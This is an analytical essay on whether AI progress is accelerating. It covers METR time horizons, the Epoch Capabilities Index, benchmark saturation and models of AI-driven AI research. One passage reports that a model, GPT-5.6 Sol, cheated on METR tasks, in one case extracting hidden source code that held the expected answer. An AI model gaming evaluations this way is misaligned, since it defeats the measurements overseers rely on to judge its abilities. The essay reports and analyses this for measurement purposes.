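All of these estimates are above 3.2 hours, and the same changes made little difference to the horizons of older models, so the forecast from Claude 3.7 Sonnet was too low whichever estimate is used. But the lowest estimates almost match the forecast from o3.

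Musk can fairly cite this as a case where extrapolation was too cautious, but it is only one forecast over one year, and the choice of starting model makes a difference of nearly a factor of two.

### A break, a bend or a jump

The faster growth could be a trend break, the start of superexponential growth, or a one-off gain after which the horizon goes back to doubling roughly every seven months.

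The measurements give little support for continuing acceleration. The horizon doubled every 80 days from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and every 97 days from there to Opus 4.6, so doubling times did not keep getting shorter. The intervals are too wide for this difference to be evidence of a slowdown either. METR compared several curves on the data up to March 2025 and found that a plain exponential fitted much better than one that shoots up towards infinity. The best argument for superexponential growth is theoretical. A system that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite horizon, which steady exponential growth would never reach. In its January note, METR accepts this argument but adds that there is little data on how quickly doubling times would shrink.

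Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are the obvious candidate for a one-off gain. OpenAI released its first in September 2024, shortly before the time horizon departed from its earlier trend. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) proposes that the models' underlying abilities had levelled off and that reasoning then produced a second, temporary rise. It argues that an S-shaped curve fits METR's data, but acknowledges that the data can't rule out continued exponential growth. METR replies that growth has shown no sign of slowing, and that an S-shaped curve fitted only to data from before a slowdown can level off at almost any height.

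Measuring models without written-out reasoning is a more direct test. *Think Fast* (2026) did this on a large set of benchmark questions and found that horizons doubled only about once a year (every 246 to 387 days, depending on the subject). This fits the idea that reasoning accounts for much of the recent speed, but because the slower trend was also exponential, it fits less well with the idea that underlying abilities had levelled off.

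A later result makes levelling off even less plausible. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put the same questions to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Without chain of thought (CoT), the written reasoning, Astra's horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes, and the UK AI Security Institute got 30 minutes on mathematics alone. *Think Fast*, using data up to April 2026, had projected that horizons would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra appears to have reached that level about three years early, though its exact horizon is uncertain because it got nearly all of the questions right.

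If reasoning had given METR's time horizons a one-off boost by the time of o3, growth should have returned to its old rate afterwards. The horizon would then have been 5.4 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and 6.6 hours for Mythos two months later. METR's standard estimates are 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and at least 16 for Mythos, and even the lower end of the interval for Mythos is 8.5 hours. Only the most sceptical estimates for Opus 4.6 are consistent with a one-off boost, and nobody has published equally sceptical estimates for Mythos. A lasting increase in the growth rate is the more likely explanation, though it rests on a single year of data.

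The choice of tasks also accounts for some of the apparent speed. On METR's original tasks, the horizon rose from 8.5 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to 289 minutes for Opus 4.5, doubling every 147 days. On the enlarged suite, it rose from 3.6 to 320 minutes, doubling every 116 days. The new mix of tasks lowered the estimate for GPT-4 and slightly raised the one for Opus 4.5. METR thinks the added tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty and considers the new suite an improvement. The March correction has a smaller effect. Taking the full 20 percent off Opus 4.5's horizon lengthens the doubling time only from 116 to 122 days.

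*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates each task's difficulty from which models had solved it, and finds that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

This probably doesn't explain away the rapid growth of 2024, even though horizons were passing through that range at the time. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time, so its fitted curves cut straight across the flat stretch. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes, their results lined up almost perfectly with METR's horizons. METR's chart therefore seems to track ability quite well, even where its labels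 in minutes are wrong.

### Objections to the minutes

Critics of the chart often question the choice of people who supplied the human times. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its own peers, and that the tasks are contrived. METR has acknowledged the second problem. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, while most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that a program can't grade.

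METR's figures for how long tasks take people are rough. By its analysis, 80 percent of individual timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Where nobody completed a task under valid conditions, METR uses an estimate, and 80 percent of these estimates fall within a factor of four. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29 percent of the tasks in the enlarged suite rely on such estimates. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks.

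The measured length of a task also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues gave a few real issues from METR's software to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. AI models succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore compares its time horizons to the work of a new hire, not an experienced employee.

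METR responds that such errors move the line up or down without changing its slope. If every task really took half as long, every horizon would halve and the doubling time would stay the same. Random errors also matter little when task lengths span a factor of about 10,000.

The answer fails if the errors depend on task length, which seems to have happened with SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues for which annotators had guessed how long an engineer would need. When Kwa and colleagues repeated their calculation on it, the doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 on METR's tasks, partly because the annotators seem to have underestimated the time needed for the easiest issues. METR's January note reports a related worry from Tom Cunningham, a colleague of its author, that METR could be misjudging how much growth accelerated in 2025 if the estimates for long tasks are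 systematically wrong.

Only a large error of this kind would remove the acceleration altogether. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 205-fold, while doubling every 207 days would have given 35-fold growth. To explain the difference, METR would have to have overstated the length of its long tasks about sixfold relative to its short ones. That seems unlikely, since most individual estimates are within a factor of four and err in both directions. A twofold or threefold overstatement is more plausible, but growth would still be somewhat faster than before.

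The restriction to software is a more serious limit. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other benchmarks, with these results:

- In science questions, mathematics contests and programming, horizons were between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months.
- When models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software, partly because the models saw poorly.

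METR also reports in its January note that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes at making coffee in the real world. So fast growth isn't limited to software, but the horizon in one field is a poor guide to the horizon in another.

In some fields the measure breaks down, because the time a task takes humans does not predict whether AI can complete it. METR found only a weak relationship for questions about videos. According to Nguyen and Fithian, Mertens and colleagues (2026) found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Similarly, OpenAI found that the price of a freelance software job, presumably a fair guide to the hours involved, had no correlation with whether a model could do it. METR's January note says its author still doesn't know why.

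The METR team also scored its tasks for "messiness", using 16 features such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the model works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar pace on both. This is some evidence that the growth rate also applies to more realistic work, though even the messiest tasks had to be ones a program could mark. AI companies train their models extensively on that kind of task, so such benchmarks tend to overstate how well models do on other work.

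The 50% standard is lenient, since few employers would delegate work that fails half the time. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) said that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, at a time when METR's best 50% horizon was over five hours. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons doubled every 204 days, practically the same rate as 50% horizons, so a stricter standard delays each milestone without changing the pace. If the 80% horizon is a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, the delay at that rate is about 16 months.

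Nobody has tested whether this also holds at a 99 percent success rate, which some work requires. METR expects a similar trend but says that measuring it would take around 300 varied tasks at each length, nearly all free of faults. If 2 percent of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98 percent, and every 99 percent horizon would be measured as zero.

### The tasks ran out

Estimating a horizon requires tasks that the model fails. By February 2026, METR (2026) was describing even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and none takes longer than 30 hours. When METR added Mythos to its chart in May, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

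A handful of tasks can already change the results for the best models. Opus 4.6's horizon falls by 40 percent when METR leaves out the published tasks, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning problems rated at eight hours each. One of these problems involves training a small chatbot by reinforcement learning, which Opus 4.6 did successfully on every attempt and Opus 4.5 had never done. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on any of the published tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them.

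The small number of tasks also affected estimates for earlier models. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the 2025 suite had 14 tasks between one and four hours long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at nearly 60 percent of those lasting one to two hours and at none of those lasting two to four. The logistic curve can't drop that sharply, so the estimated horizon was 59 minutes.

Failures on very easy tasks can lengthen a model's measured time horizon. The curve is fitted on the assumption that a strong model almost never fails a one-minute task. When one does, the fit flattens the whole curve and moves the 50% point to longer tasks. METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its record. If the test had included more long tasks that the model failed, those results would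 have determined the far end of the curve.

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three answers that could not all be right. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
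|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | – |

The first and last measurements differ by a factor of at least 24, or about four and a half doublings. That is 13 months of progress at one doubling every 89 days, and more than two and a half years at the older rate. METR did not consider any of the three measurements robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. That judgement is reasonable, but it relies partly on the trend, so Sol's result can't then be evidence of whether the trend has changed.

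METR's chart still ended with Mythos when Nguyen and Fithian published their analysis in October 2026. The usual way of fitting the trend also limits how much further progress it can show. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extends METR's trend to study the software business, follows METR's rule of leaving out any model whose horizon exceeds 16 hours. From now on, the fit would exclude a model that made a large advance but include one that scored 11 hours, which would pull the line down.

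Longer tasks would let METR measure longer horizons, but METR would have to decide what those tasks should contain. Its current tasks are all self-contained and none requires a model to interact with a person, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason why difficulty should keep rising evenly with length beyond the current range. If it rises more slowly on the new tasks, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, horizons will appear to rise sharply even if ability keeps growing at the same rate.

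## Benchmark scores combined into one index

METR's time horizon became unreliable once the best models could do nearly all of its tasks. Ordinary benchmarks reach that point much sooner. Epoch AI finds that most of them saturate within one to three years, meaning that top scores get close to 100 percent.

The cap at 100 percent also distorts the measured pace of progress while a benchmark is still in use. The table shows what the results would be on two equally hard benchmarks if ability rose by a constant 14 points a year on some scale and scores followed a logistic curve, the S-shape that METR fits to its tasks. The two benchmarks have the slopes that Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives for ARC-AGI, which consists of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, which consists of unusual machine-learning problems.

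| Time | Ability | Steep benchmark (ARC-AGI) | Shallow benchmark (WeirdML) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years before the midpoint | 117 | 0.3% | 10% |
| One year before | 131 | 5% | 25% |
| Midpoint | 145 | 50% | 50% |
| One year after | 159 | 95% | 75% |
| Two years after | 173 | 99.7% | 90% |

Although ability rose at the same rate throughout, scores on the steep benchmark barely changed in the first year, rose by 45 percentage points in each of the next two, and barely changed in the fourth. Scores on the shallow benchmark tracked ability more closely because its tasks vary more in difficulty, so models kept solving more of them as they improved.

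### How the index compares models that took different tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids the cap by estimating the ability behind the scores. It builds on the *Rosetta Stone* paper, whose data also produced one of the estimates of algorithmic progress. Each model gets an ability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. METR's formula has the same shape, but METR bases difficulty on human working times, while Epoch AI infers it from the models' scores. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who took different exams.

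Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can be compared through a third model that was tested on both of theirs. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 50 percent on the older one, so its ability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Model B scores 88 percent on the older benchmark, which puts it 20 points above A. B also scores 12 percent on the newer benchmark, which puts it 20 points below that benchmark's difficulty. If model C scores 50 percent on the newer benchmark, its ability equals that difficulty, so it must be 40 points above A.

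In practice there are many such chains, and Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. The current version gives each model a range of plausible values, and includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10 and 90 percent. The calculation uses no release dates or training compute, so it does not force scores to rise in a straight line over time.

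Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so it would be wrong to say that GPT-5 is 15 percent more able than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A 10-point increase affects some benchmarks more than others, multiplying the odds of success by about eight on ARC-AGI and by a little over two on WeirdML. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was launched.

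A single number predicts individual scores fairly well, explaining on average 81 percent of the variation in scores among benchmarks with more than 40 results, according to Ho and colleagues. But the errors follow a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted at coding and worse on a test that uses images. Newer models also have uneven strengths. In figures from Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scores 64.9 percent on simulated robotics compared with 29.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra, but the two are less than three points apart at reading charts.

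### Two hard tests that filled up within months

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5 percent when it launched in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 was still below 10 percent in early 2026, while GPT-5.5 reached about 75 percent and Claude Fable 5 reached 88. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claims 98 percent for the model it released in September.

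The ECI shows much steadier progress over the same months. It rose by about 9 points between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5, while the Tier 4 score rose by at least 65 percentage points. Between GPT-5.5 and Astra, the ECI rose by another 8 points, while the Tier 4 score rose by 23 of the 25 percentage points it had left to gain.

The 5 percent score from 2025 and the 98 percent score from 2026 are not strictly comparable, because they come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, after finding errors that affected 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43. But the corrections can't explain most of the rise, because scores on the new version alone vary widely among the models that The Decoder compares.

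Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, recorded a best score of about 0.5 percent at its release in March 2026 and 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 in July. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives two results for GPT-6 Astra from the same day in September, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The lower score comes from a standard harness that is the same for all models, and the higher one from a harness with memory-management features that OpenAI designed.

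The right figure for measuring pace is 62.7, because it can be compared with the earlier scores. OpenAI quotes 99.9 on its launch page. If ARC-AGI-3 had the same slope as the original ARC-AGI, the formula would convert the gap between the two results into 30 points of ability, or about two years of progress at 14 points a year. An index built from scores like these depends heavily on everyone running the tests the same way.

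### The faster rate since 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tested whether the index had accelerated. The data covered 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 had set a new record. Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates for a change of pace, and for each one fitted two straight lines that met at that date. In the best fit, the pace rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5 on 8 April 2024. The later pace is 1.85 times the earlier one, which Epoch AI rounds to a 90 percent acceleration.

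Two lines will always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI used two standard criteria that penalise extra complexity. They favoured the break by factors of 13.5 and 5.7, which is moderate evidence. Epoch AI also repeated the analysis on random resamples of the data and got these 90 percent intervals:

| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rate before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
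| Rate after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Later rate divided by earlier rate | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

Some acceleration is therefore likely, though its size is uncertain. The speed-up could still be a false alarm. When Ho and colleagues ran a similar detector on artificial data in which ability never accelerated, it detected a doubling of the rate 38 percent of the time. The speed-up they found in the real data was just under that threshold, at 1.95-fold. But a false alarm should have faded as new models came out, and the faster rate has continued.

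The date of the break is slightly odd. The usual explanation is reasoning models, but OpenAI released the first of those in September 2024, after the whole interval estimated for the break. The method probably explains the mismatch, because it requires the two lines to meet. If ability had jumped in September and then grown faster, the best-fitting meeting point would fall some months before the jump.

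Epoch AI later fitted separate lines to the record-setting models with and without reasoning, without requiring the lines to meet. The line for reasoning models starts nearly 5 points above the other in September 2024, a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the rate of non-reasoning models. Reasoning models also improved faster from then on, by 14 points a year compared with 6 for the others.

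Forecasters who relied on the old trend would have greatly underestimated progress. Adding 8.3 points a year to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's June 2024 score of 130, they would have expected a score of 150 in November 2026, but GPT-5 reached it 15 months earlier.

### A new steady rate

There is little sign that the rate kept rising after 2024, as it should have if AI were continuing to accelerate. The record rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The uncertainty in Fable 5's score alone means the second rate could be anywhere from 11 to 19, so a modest speedup or slowdown could have gone unnoticed.

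Extrapolation worked well again once the new rate was known. GPT-5.2 Pro held the record in December 2025 with 155.1 points. At the new rate of 15.5 points a year, the record would reach 162.7 in June 2026, and Fable 5 scored 162.5.

The record score rises in steps, so progress can look slow or fast for a few months. No model beat Fable 5 over the rest of the summer, and by late August the record was 2.5 points below the trend line. Epoch AI then scored GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, nearly 2 points above the line. From GPT-5 to Astra, the score rose by about 16 points a year.

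Epoch AI's *GPT-5.1*, a page from the index's model list, shows a later and even higher best score of 173, which the trend line does not reach until March 2027. Some of this gap above the trend may come from re-estimating the whole index, because GPT-5.1's own score also rose, from 149.6 to 151. The new record falls within the 90 percent range that Epoch AI had projected for mid-November 2026, about 164 to 174, so it is not clear evidence of another acceleration, but a few more records this far above the line would be.

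The steady rate since 2024 is the best-supported description of the data, but not the only possible one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight trend shapes, including a straight line, two separate lines and several curves that steepen continuously. Epoch AI fitted each to the early data, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added another AI model to the data and repeated the process. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall on the ECI, on METR's time horizons and on an index of mathematics tests, but some of the steepening curves came close.

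### Whether a straight line means steady progress

The ECI's scale is partly a convention, because it depends on the choice of a logistic curve. Epoch AI could replace every ability C with 2^(C/5) and adjust the formula to match, and every predicted score would stay the same. Ability would then double with every 5 points on the old scale, so a steady gain of 14 points a year would become exponential growth with a doubling time of about 130 days. This alternative is natural because 5 points once corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. People who disagree about whether recent progress is linear or exponential may therefore be describing the same results.

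The claim that AI sped up in 2024 depends less on the choice of scale than the claim that its pace has been steady since. Smoothly stretching the scale can't create or remove a sudden break, because it multiplies the rates just before and just after the break by the same factor. The later rate would still be 1.85 times the earlier one. Stretching could straighten a gradual bend, though, and 17 noisy points don't show clearly whether the change in 2024 was sudden or gradual.

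### Training for the tests, and choosing them

Developers can tune their models to the benchmarks and choose to publish only their best results. Epoch AI reduces selective reporting by running some tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards, but it accepts that tuning still affects the index.

Epoch AI found no acceleration on the second version of WeirdML, where a single straight line fitted the data best. This benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. The result is weak evidence because the data include only about a year of models from before reasoning models. Still, the three measures that did accelerate are all weighted towards mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answer. Their agreement is weaker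 evidence of a general acceleration than it would be if they covered different kinds of work, and progress may have sped up less in abilities that are harder to check.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the scores. In July 2026 Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced 13 newly tracked benchmarks, seven of which feed into the ECI. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* describes how the testing company Artificial Analysis revised its rival index twice within about a week in September, dropping a saturated science test and adding harder ones. Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 66 to 53 and GPT-6 Astra from 61 to 53, so a five-point lead became a tie although neither model had changed. Because the ECI estimates how hard each benchmark is, adding a hard one should not lower every score in this way, but a different mix can still favour one model or change the apparent rate of progress.

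Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, which differs from Epoch AI's on recent progress. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's version includes more coding and long practical tasks, while mathematics drives more of the recent rise in Epoch AI's. *Over eight months of progress in two* points out that, on Anthropic's version, Claude Mythos Preview represented about half a year of normal progress in two months. Epoch AI's September data contain no score for that model. According to Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. METR based this partly on Anthropic's index and on models the company had not released. If the estimate is right, a second acceleration may have begun inside Anthropic before the public index could show it.

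## AI used to speed up AI research

If progress at Anthropic really has doubled, as METR estimated in November 2026, an obvious possible cause is that the company's models now do much of its research. Better AI speeds up research, which in turn produces better AI. Musk hinted at this loop in Shanghai, and people in the field call it recursive self-improvement. It is the best candidate for turning steady growth into lasting acceleration, but whether it does depends on how strong the loop is. Engineers have designed chips on computers for decades, for example, and the growth of transistor counts never sped up as a result.

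### When a loop speeds things up

Economists describe research with a production function, an equation that turns effort into progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, and Tadepalli both build on one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, which here means how efficiently AI methods use compute. R is research effort, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, while β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

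g = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

With constant effort, growth slows as A rises. Keeping it steady takes exponentially growing effort, which is how chip makers sustained Moore's law.

With AI, better technology now supplies some of the research effort. Suppose research effort R rises in proportion to A^m. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λm − β). The ratio r = λm/β compares how much each gain helps further research with how much harder it makes the next gain. As A rises, growth speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. The table assumes that β is 1 and that the first doubling of A takes 12 months.

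| r | Months taken by each of the first five doublings | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (growth fades) | 12, 17, 24, 34, 48 | 75 years |
| 1 (growth stays steady) | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1.5 (growth accelerates) | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 3.3 years |

If r is 1.5, the equation gives infinite technology after 3.4 years. No real system can reach that, so r would have to fall along the way.

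The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" produce an intelligence explosion. But under the equation, if r is below 1, handing all research to AI gives a large boost that then fades, rather than an explosion. In Tadepalli's model, growth can accelerate even while people still do part of the work.

### What can hold the loop back

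When one part of a job speeds up, the other parts limit how much faster the whole job gets, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If coding takes three-quarters of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job gets only about three times faster, and even instant coding would make it only four times faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's engineers now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

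Experiments are probably a more important limit, because they need chips as well as ideas and already took up most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. Ten times as many ideas on the same chips will achieve little if ideas are useless without large experiments to test them, but the limit is much looser if good judgement can replace many experiments. One study tried to measure how far researchers and compute can replace each other in AI research, but its results were inconclusive.

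Better methods may also need growing compute to deliver their gains, as the Transformer did. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the available compute sets a limit on ability, so that with fixed compute, ability would stop rising at that limit however good the methods became. They also offer a more hopeful reading, in which laboratories found methods that suit large budgets because their budgets were growing, and would have found different methods if their budgets had not grown.

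A loop can also accelerate for a while and then stall. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that process's compute use to zero, total efficiency only doubles. Some processes are also close to a natural limit. For example, code that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where a computer can quickly check the result, so they think early gains could come in spurts and could be much larger in coding and mathematics than in messier work.

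### What the laboratories report about themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much AI contributes to their research. Each company measured itself, often using its own models for the evaluation, and outsiders can't check most of the results.

Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its products and systems in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

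Anthropic also tests each new model by having it speed up the same program, which trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The test is useful for comparing models, but Anthropic warns that the 52-fold result is not a real-world training speed-up, because it depends heavily on how much the starting program can be improved.

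METR tested six AI models on a similar task, the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contributors had already made training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements, and METR gave the models a highly optimised version from March 2026. The Decoder reports that AI agents have made only small contributions so far. People need roughly 16 hours of work for each further 1 percent gain. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick apples. A robot quickly strips the branches it can reach, and further progress then depends on building a taller robot.

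In September 2026 Anthropic added an R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, gives the definitions that matter most:

- At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction.
- At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

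Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, but did not work fully autonomously in any of the areas measured. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much Claude was involved.

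The index's striking rise from under 1 to 26 percent is weak evidence of how fast ability is growing. Like a score on a steep benchmark, the index can jump when many tasks move from one level to the next at about the same time. It also can't keep multiplying at the same rate, because it would pass its maximum of 100 percent within three months.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. But people had stepped in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the preceding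 months, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since tracking began in January 2025, although researchers had much more compute.

OpenAI doesn't expect the overall pace of progress to keep up with these numbers. Most of them measure activity, so an agent that spends three days on a failed idea counts the same as one that spends three days on a discovery.

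### From more code to faster progress

The best-known early experiment on AI and productivity, a 2025 METR trial, found that experienced open-source developers were less productive with the AI tools of early that year. Those tools are now long out of date, so the trial is mainly of historical interest. In METR's 2026 survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. The survey asked different people for their own impressions, so it is not a repeat of the trial. METR's research has also shown that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

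Anthropic's staff gave a higher figure. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 people on its research teams was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Even a fourfold gain in output is only half the eightfold rise in code, and it doesn't measure how fast AI improves.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling the overall pace of progress would require a roughly 40-fold uplift, about ten times the one observed. Redwood Research is very sceptical of this and guesses that speeding up researchers' work fivefold would be enough. It puts the figure in the AI Futures Project's model at around eightfold. If overall pace rises as a fixed power of researchers' speed, a genuine fourfold speed-up would make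 progress 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's figure, 1.6 on the AI Futures Project's and 1.8 on Redwood Research's.

This disagreement is about how much compute and other bottlenecks limit research, which productivity surveys can't settle. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled fits poorly with Anthropic's own conversion of productivity uplift into progress, unless the uplift grew enormously after the spring or the company sped up in other ways, such as by buying more compute.

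### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop's strength. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. It happens if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

(return to research) × (extra research effort per point of ability) × (points of ability per unit of efficiency) > 1

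The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research inputs both triple each year, so the return is 1. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by about 6.5 points when efficiency grows by a factor of e (about 2.72). For the product to exceed 1, each additional point must raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

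They estimate the actual gain from Anthropic's survey. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, it rose about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold rise.

This is probably the best available estimate, but it is fragile. The table changes one assumption at a time.

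| Assumption | Gain in research effort per point | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold uplift, spread evenly over 16 points | 9% | 15% |
| Twofold uplift, the top of METR's survey range | 4% | 15% |
| Fourfold uplift for staff, who account for a third of research inputs | 3% | 15% |
| Fourfold uplift, all gained in the last 8 points | 19% | 15% |
| Methods improve 10 times a year instead of 3 | 9% | 7% |

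Two of the changes reverse the conclusion. The calculation assumes steady progress over the 16 points for convenience, but Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. The tenfold rate is Anson Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress. Other errors work in the opposite direction. Research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If so, each unit of input is yielding less progress than the calculation assumes, and the threshold should be higher.

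In a note on the paper (METR, 2026), two of its authors describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The evidence only moderately favours the view that the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli's October 2026 paper splits the contribution of AI into two parts, capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. With compute and staff fixed, the acceleration can sustain itself only if both improve fast enough.

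If only efficiency improves, human work becomes the bottleneck. Suppose AI does 90 percent of the tasks instantly, only people can do the rest, and research needs every task in fixed proportion. The whole staff can move to the remaining 10 percent, so research gets at most ten times faster. If only capability improves, the same stock of compute must cover more tasks, and the laboratory gains no additional automated workers.

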